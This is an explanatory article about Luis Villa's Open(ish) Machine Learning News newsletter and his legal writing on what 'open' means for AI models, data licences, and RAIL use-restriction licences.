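# Luis Villa's newsletter Open(ish) Machine Learning News and his writing on open AI

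## Luis Villa, the newsletter and the word "open(ish)"

*Open(ish) Machine Learning News* is a newsletter that the American lawyer Luis Villa started in 2022. It covers what "open" means when developers not only write software but also train it on data. "Open(ish)" is Villa's own term for work that is inspired by traditional open source but does not follow its rules, or does not follow them yet.

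Villa was a programmer before he was a lawyer. According to his profile *Luis Villa*, he did quality assurance and management for GNOME, a free desktop for Linux, and for the startup Ximian, and he maintained an operating system for Lego's Mindstorms robots. After law school he went to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where he led the drafting of version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License. He later advised Google in its litigation over Android and served as deputy general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. He then co-founded Tidelift, a company that supports the maintainers of open-source software, which SonarSource bought in 2024. According to UC Law SF's *Luis Villa*, he is now SonarSource's vice president for legal matters in product and policy, an adjunct professor at the school, and a board member of Creative Commons and of the water-data project OpenET.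 He has also sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and chaired its licensing committee, so he has first-hand knowledge of the rules that the "(ish)" in his newsletter's title sets aside.

His interest in machine learning predates the newsletter by at least five years. Villa (2017), in *Machine Learning and Open Licensing*, told an audience of lawyers in Barcelona how quickly image recognition had become ordinary. Google was experimenting with it in 2011, Yahoo was marketing it in 2014, and by 2017 interns could do it. He attributed this partly to better algorithms and graphics chips and partly to data, since developers could now train on millions of photographs instead of dozens. If data makes a new class of software possible, and the law may protect that data, lawyers have a part in deciding who gets to build that software.

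### Open source and machine learning in outline

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, which a computer can run. Someone who has only the binary can use the program but will struggle to change it. Copyright restricts copying and adaptation by default, so people need permission from the licence as well as access to the source code. Permissive licences require little more than credit. Copyleft licences, the best known being the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who shares a changed version to do so under the same terms.

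The OSI, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licences that meet it. A central clause of the Definition forbids restrictions on use, so a licence that barred weapons makers from running a program would fail, even if many people sympathised with its aim. A shared definition lets strangers combine each other's code without checking every licence for unexpected terms. In MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* (2024), Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, argued that a clear, widely accepted definition lowers the cost of compliance and reduces friction.

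Machine learning fits this scheme badly. Developers gather training data, such as text or images, and run a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until they turn inputs into useful outputs, instead of writing out the system's behaviour line by line. The set of numbers is the model, and the individual numbers are its weights. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference. Villa reassured the lawyers at his 2022 talk *Open(ish) ML* that all this was "just" very complicated probabilities, but nobody can read a list of weights the way a programmer reads source code. A person who wants to alter a model may need the data, the code, the weights or a combination of these. Axios' *"Open" software needs an AI rethink* (2024) said that the rules and licences of open source do not map easily onto AI. Many companies publish what people now call open-weight models, whose weights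 anyone can download, while withholding as much of the training data and code as they like.

### The newsletter

The newsletter was already running on 7 November 2022, when Villa presented *Open(ish) ML* and advertised the newsletter on the last slide as "weekly(ish)". On its "About" page, Villa describes a collection of links and thoughts and says he is pondering weekly publication, but "we'll see how it goes". He gives its subject as the overlap between machine learning and "various opens", including open source and open data. He wants to watch how the open movements cope with a change he considers both the most exciting and the most complicated of the millennium. He promises to look beyond licences to community, governance, ethics, business and how the wider culture understands openness.

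Villa told readers of his personal blog about the newsletter in *Writing elsewhere; the pain of moving platforms*, adding, "It is fun!" News of it also reached people outside open-source law when *Tagged Cooltech*, a recommendation on the open-education forum OEG Connect, reproduced the opening of his essay on the newsletter's name.

Villa has kept the project going for some years, though its pace is less clear. He revised the "About" page after the sale of Tidelift in 2024, since it mentions his job at SonarSource. The latest sign of activity is a blog post, *Three LLM-assisted projects*, in which he refers readers to the newsletter for more thoughts on what his recent programming means. An example in the post uses a date in November 2025, which suggests he wrote it late that year. He does not date the newsletter issue he has in mind, so late 2025 is an estimate, and later issues may well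 exist.

### Why "open(ish)"

Villa explains the name in an essay, "Why open(ish)", which he treats as a work in progress. He writes that "open" is a shortcut, a single word that people use for a mix of values, rules and techniques. The shortcut often helps. A company that wants cheap components and a hobbyist who wants to tinker can both call a project open, and work on it together, without agreeing on what openness is for. At other times people's definitions are similar but not identical, and the shared word leads to misunderstanding "and even anger".

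Villa thinks machine learning will probably launch a "third(ish) wave" of open, with its own economics, development cycles, communities and social effects, and that the people who arrive with it will redefine "open". He describes the earlier waves mainly by their tools. In the first, open developers had networked tools that were better than the proprietary ones, such as git, which most programmers now use to track and merge changes to code. The second came with the move to the cloud, which he says undermined the movement's theory of empowerment, presumably because the right to change a program is less useful when the program runs on somebody else's server.

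Villa gives four reasons to expect machine learning to unsettle the word "open" again. The first is what the technology does. The web made it easier to consume and share things, whereas machine learning promises to make it easier to understand and create them, and he expects "creation engines" to replace search engines. The second is the field's culture. Many AI practitioners put ethics at the centre of their work and reject the freedom to run a program for racist or sexist ends, a freedom that the Open Source Definition protects by forbidding limits on use. Third, regulators were giving machine learning broader scrutiny than any earlier kind of software. Finally, he expects new tools to change how people collaborate, as git and the cloud did.

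Some of this has aged well. The European Union's AI Act exempts certain open-source projects from some of its stricter requirements, as MIT Technology Review reported, so the meaning of the term now has legal consequences. Villa's own experience lends a little support to his forecast about tools. In *Three LLM-assisted projects*, Villa, a lawyer who calls himself a "very bad" developer, describes his first serious coding in about twenty years, done with the AI programming tool Claude Code. One result, which he released as free software, was a working program for a four-days-a-week family newspaper of good news. A project for one household is weak evidence of how large communities will collaborate, which was the harder part of the prediction.

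From the premise that the word is in flux, Villa draws a policy for the newsletter: he will not spend his "short life" arguing over rigid rules, and he will try hard not to gatekeep. The step is open to question. A word whose meaning is still moving may be the very word worth arguing about, since early usage tends to stick. But he does not leave the place of the rules empty. He lists the values by which he judges a project:

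- **Easy entry.** Can interested people turn up and contribute something meaningful? The cost of data and training had long seemed to him to rule this out, and for that reason he paid machine learning little attention for years.
- **Governance.** People outside the inner circle need some say, even if it amounts only to the right to fork, that is, to take a copy and develop it separately.
- **Legibility.** Outsiders, including users and governments, should be able to understand the system. He prefers this word to "transparency" because a document can be public without anyone being able to read it.
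- **Ethical outcomes.** He is willing to consider licences that enforce ethical behaviour, yet he also thinks it plausible that corporate open source does more good than harm even when it sometimes helps bad actors.

He holds less firmly to particular techniques. He likes collaboration among peers and finds a project developed entirely within one organisation fairly uninteresting, even if its licence is formally open. He considers it only "nice-to-have", for now, that individuals can repair and improve a system, because modern software is already too complex for most people to fix and machine learning is likely to be worse. This is a striking concession from an open-source lawyer, because the freedom to change a program was one of the movement's founding demands.

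Villa repeatedly criticises the emphasis on licences. On the "About" page he writes that practitioners always knew openness involved many things, while the formal definitions "over-focused on intellectual property licensing". In the essay he calls it a mistake to treat licensing as the one true way to pass on a community's norms. He had reached a similar view about data long before, in a series on his blog. There he argued that even a modest condition such as attribution, which works tolerably in software, becomes a severe obstacle when people combine databases. He also argued that database law is too broken to support copyleft, and he advised giving up licences for data and relying on norms.

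In January 2023 he added a section on power, after a friend asked how machine learning affects power in the industry and he noticed that his draft never used the word. He writes that many people joined the open movement to challenge the industry's dominant firms and were surprised when openness often strengthened those firms. He now thinks a discussion of "open" is incomplete if it leaves out power.

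### "Is it 'open'? I don't care."

Villa had been blunter in the 2022 talk, where he put those words on a slide and gave four reasons. The technology was so different, he said, that "open" could obscure as much as it illuminated. The word had never had one meaning, since it already covered approaches as different as copyleft and permissive licensing, or corporate and individual projects. Change was still coming fast, and he was "so, so tired." On the next slide, he told his audience that the world's best crafters of square pegs were on the call.

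The argument rests mostly on the point about technology, which Villa later supported by asking whether each part of a machine-learning system was open. The point about older disagreements is weaker than it seems. Copyleft and permissive licences differ a good deal, but the OSI approves both because both let anyone use the software for any purpose. Open source allowed variety but set a firm limit on what counted as open, and "open(ish)" drops that limit. The point about speed is a reason to wait before writing a definition, but it becomes less convincing as the years pass.

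Villa cared enough about definitions to have redrafted the Open Source Definition himself, prompted by conversations at two conferences in 2020 and on Twitter in 2021. He called the result a "refactoring", a programming term for reorganising code without changing what it does, and said he wanted to show how the text could become easier to understand and more useful. His model was earlier work on the Open Definition, which covers knowledge in general. Version 2.0 of that definition opens with a one-sentence summary: knowledge is open if anyone may access, use, modify and share it, subject at most to conditions that preserve its origin and openness. Villa had neither the time nor the motivation to take his draft through the OSI, so he published it for anyone who could use it.

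### The case for a strict word

Others in open source think this kind of looseness does damage. Some months before the newsletter began, the programmer Drew DeVault (2022) argued in *Open Source is defined by the OSI's Open Source Definition* that the term means what the Definition says. He was most worried about companies, such as the search-software firm Elastic, that wanted to change its meaning to suit their own business.

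In July 2023 Meta released its model Llama 2 and called it open source, although the licence restricted what users could do with it and Meta kept the training data to itself. Zuzanna Warso of the non-profit Open Future told MIT Technology Review that "open washing" of this sort is an easy public-relations win. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, makes the same charge against open-weight models generally. He argues that they benefit from the good name of open source, although outsiders can inspect and improve them far less than they can open-source models. A speaker's 2025 analysis, included in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, found that developers still use "open" inconsistently in AI.

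Villa has some answers. The suffix is a disclaimer, since nobody who calls a model open(ish) is claiming that it meets the Definition; Meta's offence was to use the full term. His values are also more demanding than the Definition in places. A company could publish a model under an impeccable licence and still fall well short of them if outsiders had no say in the model and no way to contribute. But he does not rank the values or say how many a project must satisfy, so they cannot settle a dispute with a company that disagrees, and a regulator could not apply them. They are much more useful for choosing what to cover in a column than for deciding whom a law should exempt.

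By March 2024 Villa had moved partly towards the critics' position. He told MIT Technology Review that experiments with degrees of openness were inevitable and probably healthy, but he worried that many incompatible "open-ish" licences would destroy the easy collaboration that had made open source succeed, and hurt small developers. He said the community needed to agree on a single standard soon, or industry would set its own. "Mark Zuckerberg is going to tell us all what he thinks 'open' means," he said. This is hard to reconcile with "I don't care", unless the earlier line was meant as advice for 2022 only, which the "(yet?)" in his definition of openish on the slides allows.

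He returned to the question in early 2025, after conversations at FOSDEM, a yearly gathering of open-source developers in Brussels. In a short blog post, *freedoms-for-who, revisited briefly*, he observed that the free-software movement's traditional four freedoms (to run, study, change and share a program) are aimed mostly at developers. He proposed a rough alternative based on what different groups need. Developers care most about modification, scientists about replication, governments about transparency, and businesses about the cost of re-use, since they seldom modify what they adopt. Replication and transparency require attention to the training data. He thinks the weights are enough for most developers and many businesses, who may even prefer them. If so, Marcus is right about what a scientist or a regulator loses when a company publishes only the weights, but a developer who downloads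 the same model may lose little.

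## Data, code and model: asking which part is open

Villa had distinguished between a model and its data since his 2022 talk *Open(ish) ML*. According to *Presentations*, the list of talks on his site lu.is, he gave it at a meeting of lawyers for members of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. Villa told them that "is it open?" was the wrong question for machine learning and that they should ask "is what open?" instead. He described five stages of making a model to show what the "what" could be.

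### The five stages

Developers begin by getting data. Villa called 3 terabytes a moderate amount and said a state-of-the-art open(ish) image dataset was 240 terabytes. Some developers then clean the data, though he thought this might now be optional, depending on the technique.

Next, developers process the data, turning text or pictures into numbers that a program can train on. This may include picking out useful features in advance, such as the edges of a building in a photograph. The tools are often traditional open source software, but the processed data reflects the developer's choices and may still be proprietary, just as a program built with an open compiler can be closed.

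The third stage is training, which produces the model. Villa said this is where the "darkest magic" happens. Developers often use open tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow but add a lot of custom configuration and code. Villa described the model as a multi-dimensional matrix of numbers and told the lawyers to ignore the words "parameters" and "weights". Since a model consists of its weights, he did not treat them as another layer that could be licensed separately.

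Villa found deployment, which puts the model on real systems, legally dull because it resembles installing a binary. In the last stage, inference, software turns an input into a number, feeds it through the matrix, gets another number back and converts that into text or an image. Here too, the general frameworks were often open, but the specific implementations were often closed.

Villa asked whether each of the things somebody might license is open: the data, the code for training and inference, and the model. On whether the data is open, he wrote only "Complicated!" on the slide. Asking whether the training framework is open is like asking whether a compiler is open, so a yes reveals little about the product. Asking whether the model is open had mostly meant asking who could use and deploy it, though he noted "modification becoming easier".

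Villa's remarks on tools have held up well. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents training software from the non-profit research institute Ai2 that is open to everyone and can handle models with around a trillion parameters. A laboratory can publish such software without publishing a model.

### Why training is not compiling

Villa introduced training by comparing it with compiling, but later in the talk he took the comparison back: "Training is definitely not compiling." The slides give no argument for this, but his 2017 talk contains much of one. There he contrasted checking whether a photograph was taken in a park with recognising a bird. A programmer can write out every step of the first task, which involves comparing the photograph's coordinates with a map, but nobody can write out the steps for the second, so developers use training.

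A compiler translates instructions that a person has written, while a model's behaviour comes largely from its training data. The same training code run on different data would produce a different model, so someone who reads only the code will learn little about what the model does.

Changing a model by retraining it also takes more time and hardware than changing a program. A programmer can often change a line and recompile within minutes. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which announced a family of small research models on 30 November 2026, gives some idea of what training requires. The smallest model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pretrain on a machine with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. The largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on 16 such machines. The biggest open-weight models have roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the largest Olmicro model.

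### The preferred form for modification

Lawyers care about the comparison because of copyleft. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it, and anyone who distributes a binary has to provide the source. Without that definition, a company could comply by handing over something that nobody can edit in practice. Villa's slide reads "Model is not preferred form for modification, so…?" with no answer.

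A copyleft licence could treat a model either as a binary or as its own source code, but neither gives copyleft the effect it had in software. If the model is like a binary, the licence would have to demand the data and the training code, and many developers could not comply because they trained on text that belongs to other people. If the model counts as its own source, a company that fine-tunes a copyleft model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) could comply by sharing the new weights while keeping its data to itself. This rule is easy to follow, but the recipient gets much less than the source code of a program.

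It is also unclear whether copyleft can be legally enforced on a model. In 2017 Villa asked whether an array that no human can comprehend is protectable at all, and he doubted that putting ordinary open-source licences such as Apache on models made sense, though developers did so anyway. The doubt matters more for copyleft licences, which depend on having some right to enforce, than for permissive ones, which impose few conditions.

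### Licences for data

Villa's series of four blog posts against data licences, from September 2016, dealt with a similar problem. He wrote it partly as an apology for helping to draft the Open Database License (ODbL), a copyleft data licence that the mapping project OpenStreetMap uses. He had come to think the licence was a mistake.

*Copyleft and data* (2016) sets out the legal argument. Copyright applies almost everywhere on similar terms, but Villa could name only the EU, Japan, South Korea and Mexico as places with a special right that a database licence could rely on. Elsewhere the licence has to work as a contract. Someone who proves in court that the GPL is invalid still may not copy the program, because copyright applies, whereas someone who proves in the United States that a database licence is invalid may use all the data. People who dislike a database licence's conditions therefore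 have a strong reason to attack the whole licence. The same would be true of a copyleft licence on weights if courts decided that copyright does not protect them.

In a second post with the same title, he discussed practical problems. People usually combine a handful of programs but may combine hundreds of data sources, and he cited one biological dataset with more than 11,000. Software has natural boundaries where copyleft can stop, such as the line between the Linux kernel and the programs that run on it. Databases have none, so copyleft either spreads to the whole combination or does not apply at all. Even giving credit is hard, because each query may draw on different authors. In *Copyleft, attribution, and data* (2016), he said he had met well-meaning non-profits that the licence had scared away from OpenStreetMap, while corporate legal departments felt comfortable using its loopholes.

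Villa preferred norms, but he explained in *Public licenses and data* (2016) that they still need a legal base. The publisher gives up its rights using CC0, a Creative Commons document, and adds written norms about credit and sharing that nobody can enforce in court. He pointed to universities, where the norm against plagiarism works fairly well without legal enforcement.

Conflicting licence conditions are an even bigger problem for training data than for the databases Villa had in mind, because a collection of web pages has far more sources and clearing the conditions one by one is even less practical. CC0 is less help here, because a publisher can use it only for rights that it owns, and a developer who has copied other people's pages does not own the rights to them. Villa's 2017 example was a set of YouTube clips in which people had drawn boxes around objects such as cats. The film-makers,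 the people who drew the boxes and whoever selected the clips might all have rights in it. He thought American law would probably allow computers to read such material, but that it would be "hubris" to base a licence on a guess about European courts. So data can be open in the sense that anyone can download it, even if nobody had the authority to let others re-use it.

### Why a model is hard to grow

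Villa also told the lawyers that collaboration works differently in machine learning: "Organic growth is hard, because you need all the data at once." He noted that Wikipedia counts as a small dataset.

An open-source project can start as a few hundred lines of code that do one useful thing. When a stranger fixes a bug, the fix works the same day and makes the project a little more attractive to the next contributor. Wikipedia was of some use with a thousand articles, but a language model trained on that many is almost useless. Someone who contributes another document sees no effect until somebody pays for another training run. A community building a model has to find data and money before it has anything to show.

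In one of the 2016 posts, Villa wrote that many people contribute to the Linux kernel because it changes fast, not because of its licence. Getting a feature into the official version quickly takes less work than continually adapting a private one. A finished model does not change, so a company that fine-tunes its own copy loses nothing by keeping it private. If Villa was right about the kernel, open models also lack an incentive that encouraged sharing more than copyleft did.

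Some developers have since made it easier to join a project late. With Olmicro, Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the models saved at intervals during training. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026) explains that Ai2 kept the stages of training separate, so a researcher can take any checkpoint from the first stage and try a different second stage. The second stage uses 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 5.07 trillion in the largest model's first stage. An outsider can therefore test an idea about data without collecting the full training set, though Ai2 had to collect about six trillion tokens first.

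### Two current models

Two models show how Villa's questions work in practice. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, from December 2025, belongs to Ai2's flagship family, and Ai2 set out to document it completely. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is among the most powerful open-weight models.

The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists, part by part, what Ai2 has published for Olmo. The evidence for Kimi K3 is spread across several sources. The full licence is on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* listing marks the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot opened the code for parts of its infrastructure, including fast routines for the model's central calculations and tools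 for running AI agents.

| Question | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the data open? | Yes: datasets for the base model and for the later fine-tuning | No |
| Is the code open? | Yes: training, architecture and fine-tuning code | In part |
| Is the model open? | Yes: base and final versions | Anyone can download and fine-tune it, with conditions for large companies |
| What does the licence cover? | The final model, under Apache 2.0, which the OSI has approved | Weights, configuration, training and inference code, and documentation, but not training data |

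Kimi K3's licence conditions depend on revenue and number of users. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group has revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt from both rules. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot's licence of July 2025 had only the rule about the name, so the terms have become stricter. He gives Moonshot credit for describing the model as "open weight" and not as open source. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card also describes it that way, but two sentences later it calls the model "the world's first open 3T-class model", so a reader has to ask, as Villa does,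 which part is open.

Calling Kimi K3 simply open or closed would be misleading. A hospital gets nearly everything it needs to run a strong model on its own machines, but researchers get almost no information about the training data. The licence defines weights and code together as "the Software" and grants one permission for all of it, but the right to modify training code is useful only for the code that Moonshot has published.

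The questions are also useful for Olmo. Ai2 could put the Apache licence on its own model, but it could not grant permission on behalf of everyone whose writing is in the datasets. PyTorchKR notes that the Olmicro release contains only base models, although Ai2 describes it as opening "the entire training process". Ai2 reported that further training made the models better at mathematics in experiments, but it did not include the resulting models or the code for that training in the release.

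### When people can change the weights

Fine-tuning is the best reason to doubt that a model resembles a binary. Few programmers would choose to change a program by editing its binary, but developers routinely fine-tune models, and Moonshot's licence expressly allows it. In 2022 Villa told the lawyers that models were getting easier to modify, but he still said flatly that the model is not the preferred form for modification.

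Ai2's work on its own model counts against him. Ai2 had all of Olmo's data and code and could have started again to make a better model. Instead, according to its *Olmo 3* release notes, it resumed an earlier training run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think. It therefore started from the existing weights, but it also needed its dataset and training code, so the weights were only part of what it preferred to work from.

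In the same notes, Ai2 argues that many meaningful changes have to happen deep in the development process, not at the end. Marcus gives the examples of a developer who suspects that a model would be safer without any text from Reddit and another who wants to leave common law out of a model that reasons about statutes. Both would have to filter the data before training, which they cannot do with only the weights. He compares an open-weight model to a cake without its recipe, since one can add icing but cannot change the ingredients.

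The form a developer prefers therefore depends on the change they want to make. A developer who wants to give a model a new tone or a specialised skill prefers the weights, perhaps with some code, while one who wants to remove a source needs the data, the code and enough money to train again. The GPL's reference to *the* preferred form made sense because ordinary software nearly always has just one. Villa's statement was too general, and he effectively conceded this in 2025 by taking the view that weights are enough for most developers. His statement still holds for the changes that Marcus describes, which matter most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does.

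### Standards that go part by part

By 2026 several organisations were judging the openness of each part of an AI system separately. There is no sign that they got the idea from Villa, and anyone who looks at how developers build a model is likely to arrive at a similar list of parts. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) starts from the same premise as Villa, that an AI system combines software, data and learned parameters, and a developer can open or close each one independently. HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has adopted "Open Science", the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. As HAI applies the tier, a developer must release the code, tooling, training data and weights. Outsiders must also have a real way to study the work and contribute to it.

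That last condition is close to the values of easy entry and governance in Villa's essay, though his list of artefacts did not include it. The framework also has tiers, whereas Villa only asked questions. He could say that Kimi K3 is open in one respect and closed in another, but not how much the closed part should count. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, thinks a model is not open at all if people can download it but cannot examine how it was made. He calls this "open distribution".

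HAI allows one substitute for the data itself, a thorough account of it that others can audit. This is a sensible answer to the rights problem that Villa ran into with databases, since a developer can describe text it has no right to republish. It is also a real loss, because a description doesn't let anyone remove Reddit from the data and retrain the model.

The European index uses finer categories than Villa did. It lists data and weights separately for the base model and the version that users receive, so it would show the gap in the Olmicro release, which his three headings could hide. It also has six categories for documentation, which he left off his list even though he valued legibility. A developer with a large budget can satisfy nearly all of these categories. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six models along with 380 checkpoints, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data,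 about seven times what Villa called a moderate amount. The largest model has 375 billion parameters. Anyone may download its materials, but few people outside a well-funded laboratory could afford to retrain it.

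## Licences that forbid uses: the RAIL review and the Copilot lawsuit

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) set conditions based on how someone uses the model, whereas Kimi K3's licence bases them on company size. Villa reviewed the RAIL licences in autumn 2022 in *Evaluating the RAIL license family*, written for Tidelift's blog and now hosted by SonarSource. He concluded that they do not meet the Open Source Definition but might still become the most important licences of the next three to five years.

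### How a RAIL licence works

Contractor and colleagues argued in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) that developers should be able to license their systems on terms that make responsible use legally enforceable, based on their own view of how others may re-purpose them. They meant these licences to complement legislation.

The RAIL initiative, a volunteer group founded in 2019, explains in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that a RAIL licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same bans. This requirement resembles copyleft, but it doesn't oblige anyone to share the source code.

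Letters after the name show which parts of a system the bans cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. A RAIL-MS licence, for example, restricts the model and the source code. The prefix "Open" means the work is free of charge and recipients may re-license it, or anything they derive from it, on any terms that keep the bans. It does not mean the OSI has approved the licence.

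The licence for BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, restricts the model and models derived from it, but leaves the underlying source code under ordinary open-source terms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) lists breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime among the forbidden uses. Other projects can change the list, which is in an appendix, so Villa thought it more accurate to refer to particular versions than to "the RAIL-M license".

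### Whether anyone needs the licence

In the review, Villa returned to a doubt he had in 2017 about whether copyright protects models at all. Developers show some creativity in choosing how to train a model, but he considered the result closer to data than to creative expression. He wrote that if somebody accused him of violating a RAIL licence on a model, his first defence would probably be that he didn't need a licence. He repeated the point in January 2023 on the Go Time podcast episode *Who owns our code?*, saying that lawyers don't know whether copyright covers models, though they know it covers the binaries of traditional software.

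This doubt is a much bigger problem for a RAIL licence than for an Apache licence. If the licence turns out to be unnecessary, people can still use an Apache-licensed model freely, as its developer wanted. But a developer who chose RAIL to restrict some people's use of a model would have no legal way to do so unless a contract bound them.

Even if copyright clearly covered models, not every ban in a licence would be enforceable. Kit Walsh, a lawyer at the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explained why on a panel held by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) on 13 October 2022, where Villa also spoke. She points out in the transcript, *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, that nobody needs a licence for a use that does not infringe copyright. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", whatever the licence forbids.

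Villa also saw that a rich company with a model's data and code could escape the model's licence by paying to train a new one. Most people who download a model cannot afford to do this, so the licence binds them more tightly than it binds the company that made the model. By contrast, when many programmers write a copyleft program together, none of them can easily change its licence, so large contributors have to respect it as much as small ones do. While Villa was drafting the review, a small row broke out over version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which an executive of Stability AI seemed to discuss a release as if the earlier versions' licences were not binding.

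### What the bans mean and who would obey them

Villa criticised the appendix as vague because it gives one page to subjects on which legislators have written hundreds of pages and judges thousands more. Such a short text is bound to forbid some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. In his slides for *Open(ish) ML*, he wrote that the licence "tries to jam all of criminal law, tort law, and human rights law" into that page. A ban on medical advice, for example, might leave a hospital unsure whether it can use the model to translate a leaflet.

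Villa expected the ban on medical advice to have some effect, because hospitals and makers of medical devices have large compliance teams. He expected the ban on harassment to be useless, because serial harassers do not read licence agreements and software authors are in no position to pursue them. On the panel, he said a licence might also restrain governments, since their lawyers do read the terms. The licences are therefore more effective against institutions that regulators can already find than against the individuals people tend to have in mind when they ask for such bans.

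He suggested that the drafters treat these two groups separately. They could let third parties enforce the terms, as the Cryptographic Autonomy License does, or accept that criminal law deals better with criminals. They could also require companies to disclose how they use a model, which would help regulators instead of trying to do their job. Enforcement remains difficult. Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) advises developers who find a violation to contact the user, then ask the hosting platform to remove the material, and finally go to court, but acknowledges that those with limited means will struggle. Platforms can remove public copies of a model but have little power over how people use private copies.

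The drafters saw licences as one tool among several, alongside regulation and model cards, the standard documents that state what a model is for and where it fails. Villa thought they had not worked out how these tools would fit together. He also worried about whether developers could combine models whose RAIL licences forbid different uses. His "knee-jerk reaction" was to expect conflicts, though he thought variety among licences might speed up improvement and warned against standardising too early.

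McDuff and colleagues later examined seven licences of this kind and sorted 77 clauses into 22 types of restriction. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but their other restrictions varied. One of the four developers the researchers interviewed said it was difficult to know the difference between "license A and B". The researchers recommended a standard set of clauses that developers could choose from, with room for special cases such as medicine. Four interviews is a small sample, but the recommendation suggests that confusion had become a bigger problem than standardising too early.

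The clause that Villa called in some ways the most radical reserved the creator's right to update the model electronically and required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. He thought many companies would object to this more than to the bans, because it gives an outsider control over their running systems. The licence also left unresolved what should happen if a user added a feature and the next official version deliberately blocked it.

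### Why Villa expected the licences to spread

Villa thought these problems should give companies pause, but he didn't advise them to stay away. He reminded readers that the drafters had almost no legislation or case law to work from. He also thought a licence could succeed almost regardless of how well it was drafted.

It mattered more whether people could avoid the software the licence came with. Lawyers had learned the GPL because their companies used Linux, and they might learn RAIL because of Stable Diffusion and BLOOM. Hugging Face had put the RAIL licences on the menu developers choose from when they upload a model. Demand for the licences came from practitioners, whereas the leaders and funders of traditional open source often opposed limits on use. In his talk Villa wondered whether RAIL was the "GPL v1(?)" of the new community.

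He judged RAIL by whether real people were doing real collaborative work around it, a test that is not in the Open Source Definition. RAIL was doing well by that test, since programmers were already making Stable Diffusion faster and reducing the memory it needed. He conceded that a lively community can grow on dangerously flawed legal premises, as cryptocurrency had shown. Still, he urged traditional open-source lawyers to build relationships with the people writing these licences and said he would give time to it himself.

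By January 2023 he sounded less patient. He told Go Time's listeners that the industry had spent about 25 years governing the ethics of software through intellectual property, that this was "weird, and probably not very good", and that licences should stop being the first line of defence. Platforms, codes of conduct and governments could all help. This is compatible with the review, which mostly predicted that people would adopt the licences, but his readers could easily have taken it as encouragement to use them.

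### The drafters' case, and model cards

Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face who helped draft the OpenRAIL licences, defended them on the OSI panel. He said BigScience's members had wanted to share BLOOM, not to invent a legal tool, but they worried about its limitations, and neither the OSI nor Creative Commons offered a licence that dealt with those worries. He expected regulation to take about three more years. In the meantime, he thought a licence that deterred even a small share of misuse was worth having, though not a "silver bullet".

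Muñoz Ferrandis's most interesting answer to the doubt about copyright was that developers do not care. They treat a licence as a social institution, a familiar way to tell others how they want their work used, and they attach software licences even to datasets. Kat Walsh, the general counsel of Creative Commons, had come to nearly the opposite view. She said that many of the people who think about a community's norms have never read its licences, and that they learn what to do from what others do. Muñoz Ferrandis is probably right about why developers choose a licence, but that does not show that the licence will change how people who download the model behave.

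Stefano Maffulli raised the traditional objection that restricting uses would slow progress and achieve little. The founders of free software allowed every use for that reason, even though they knew someone might put their programs in a weapon. He asked whether AI researchers had considered the effect on progress. Muñoz Ferrandis replied that a draft of the EU's AI Act would reward developers who ruled out high-risk uses. That explains why a company might want the bans, but not how much they would slow research.

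Villa compared licences with model cards, a point he credited to a conversation with Muñoz Ferrandis the day before. A licence can only permit or forbid uses, whereas a model card gives people information to make finer decisions. If a translation model makes frequent mistakes, a card can report how many, and a tourist and a hospital can draw different conclusions. But a card depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. A litigator on the panel pointed out that some vendors have a commercial interest in preventing scrutiny, and described companies that had fought to keep secret the software behind DNA evidence in criminal trials.

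Villa also disagreed with Kat Walsh's argument that regulators should look at what a system does, not at how it works. He had recently been called for jury duty in a case where jury selection took two weeks. The lawyers spent much of that time asking each person about their biases on subjects such as the police, drugs and race, because nobody can second-guess the verdict afterwards. Villa likened this to writing a model card for every juror. The comparison supports documentation for decisions that lack an independent right answer. It is less persuasive for a task such as translation, where anyone with a good sample can measure the results.

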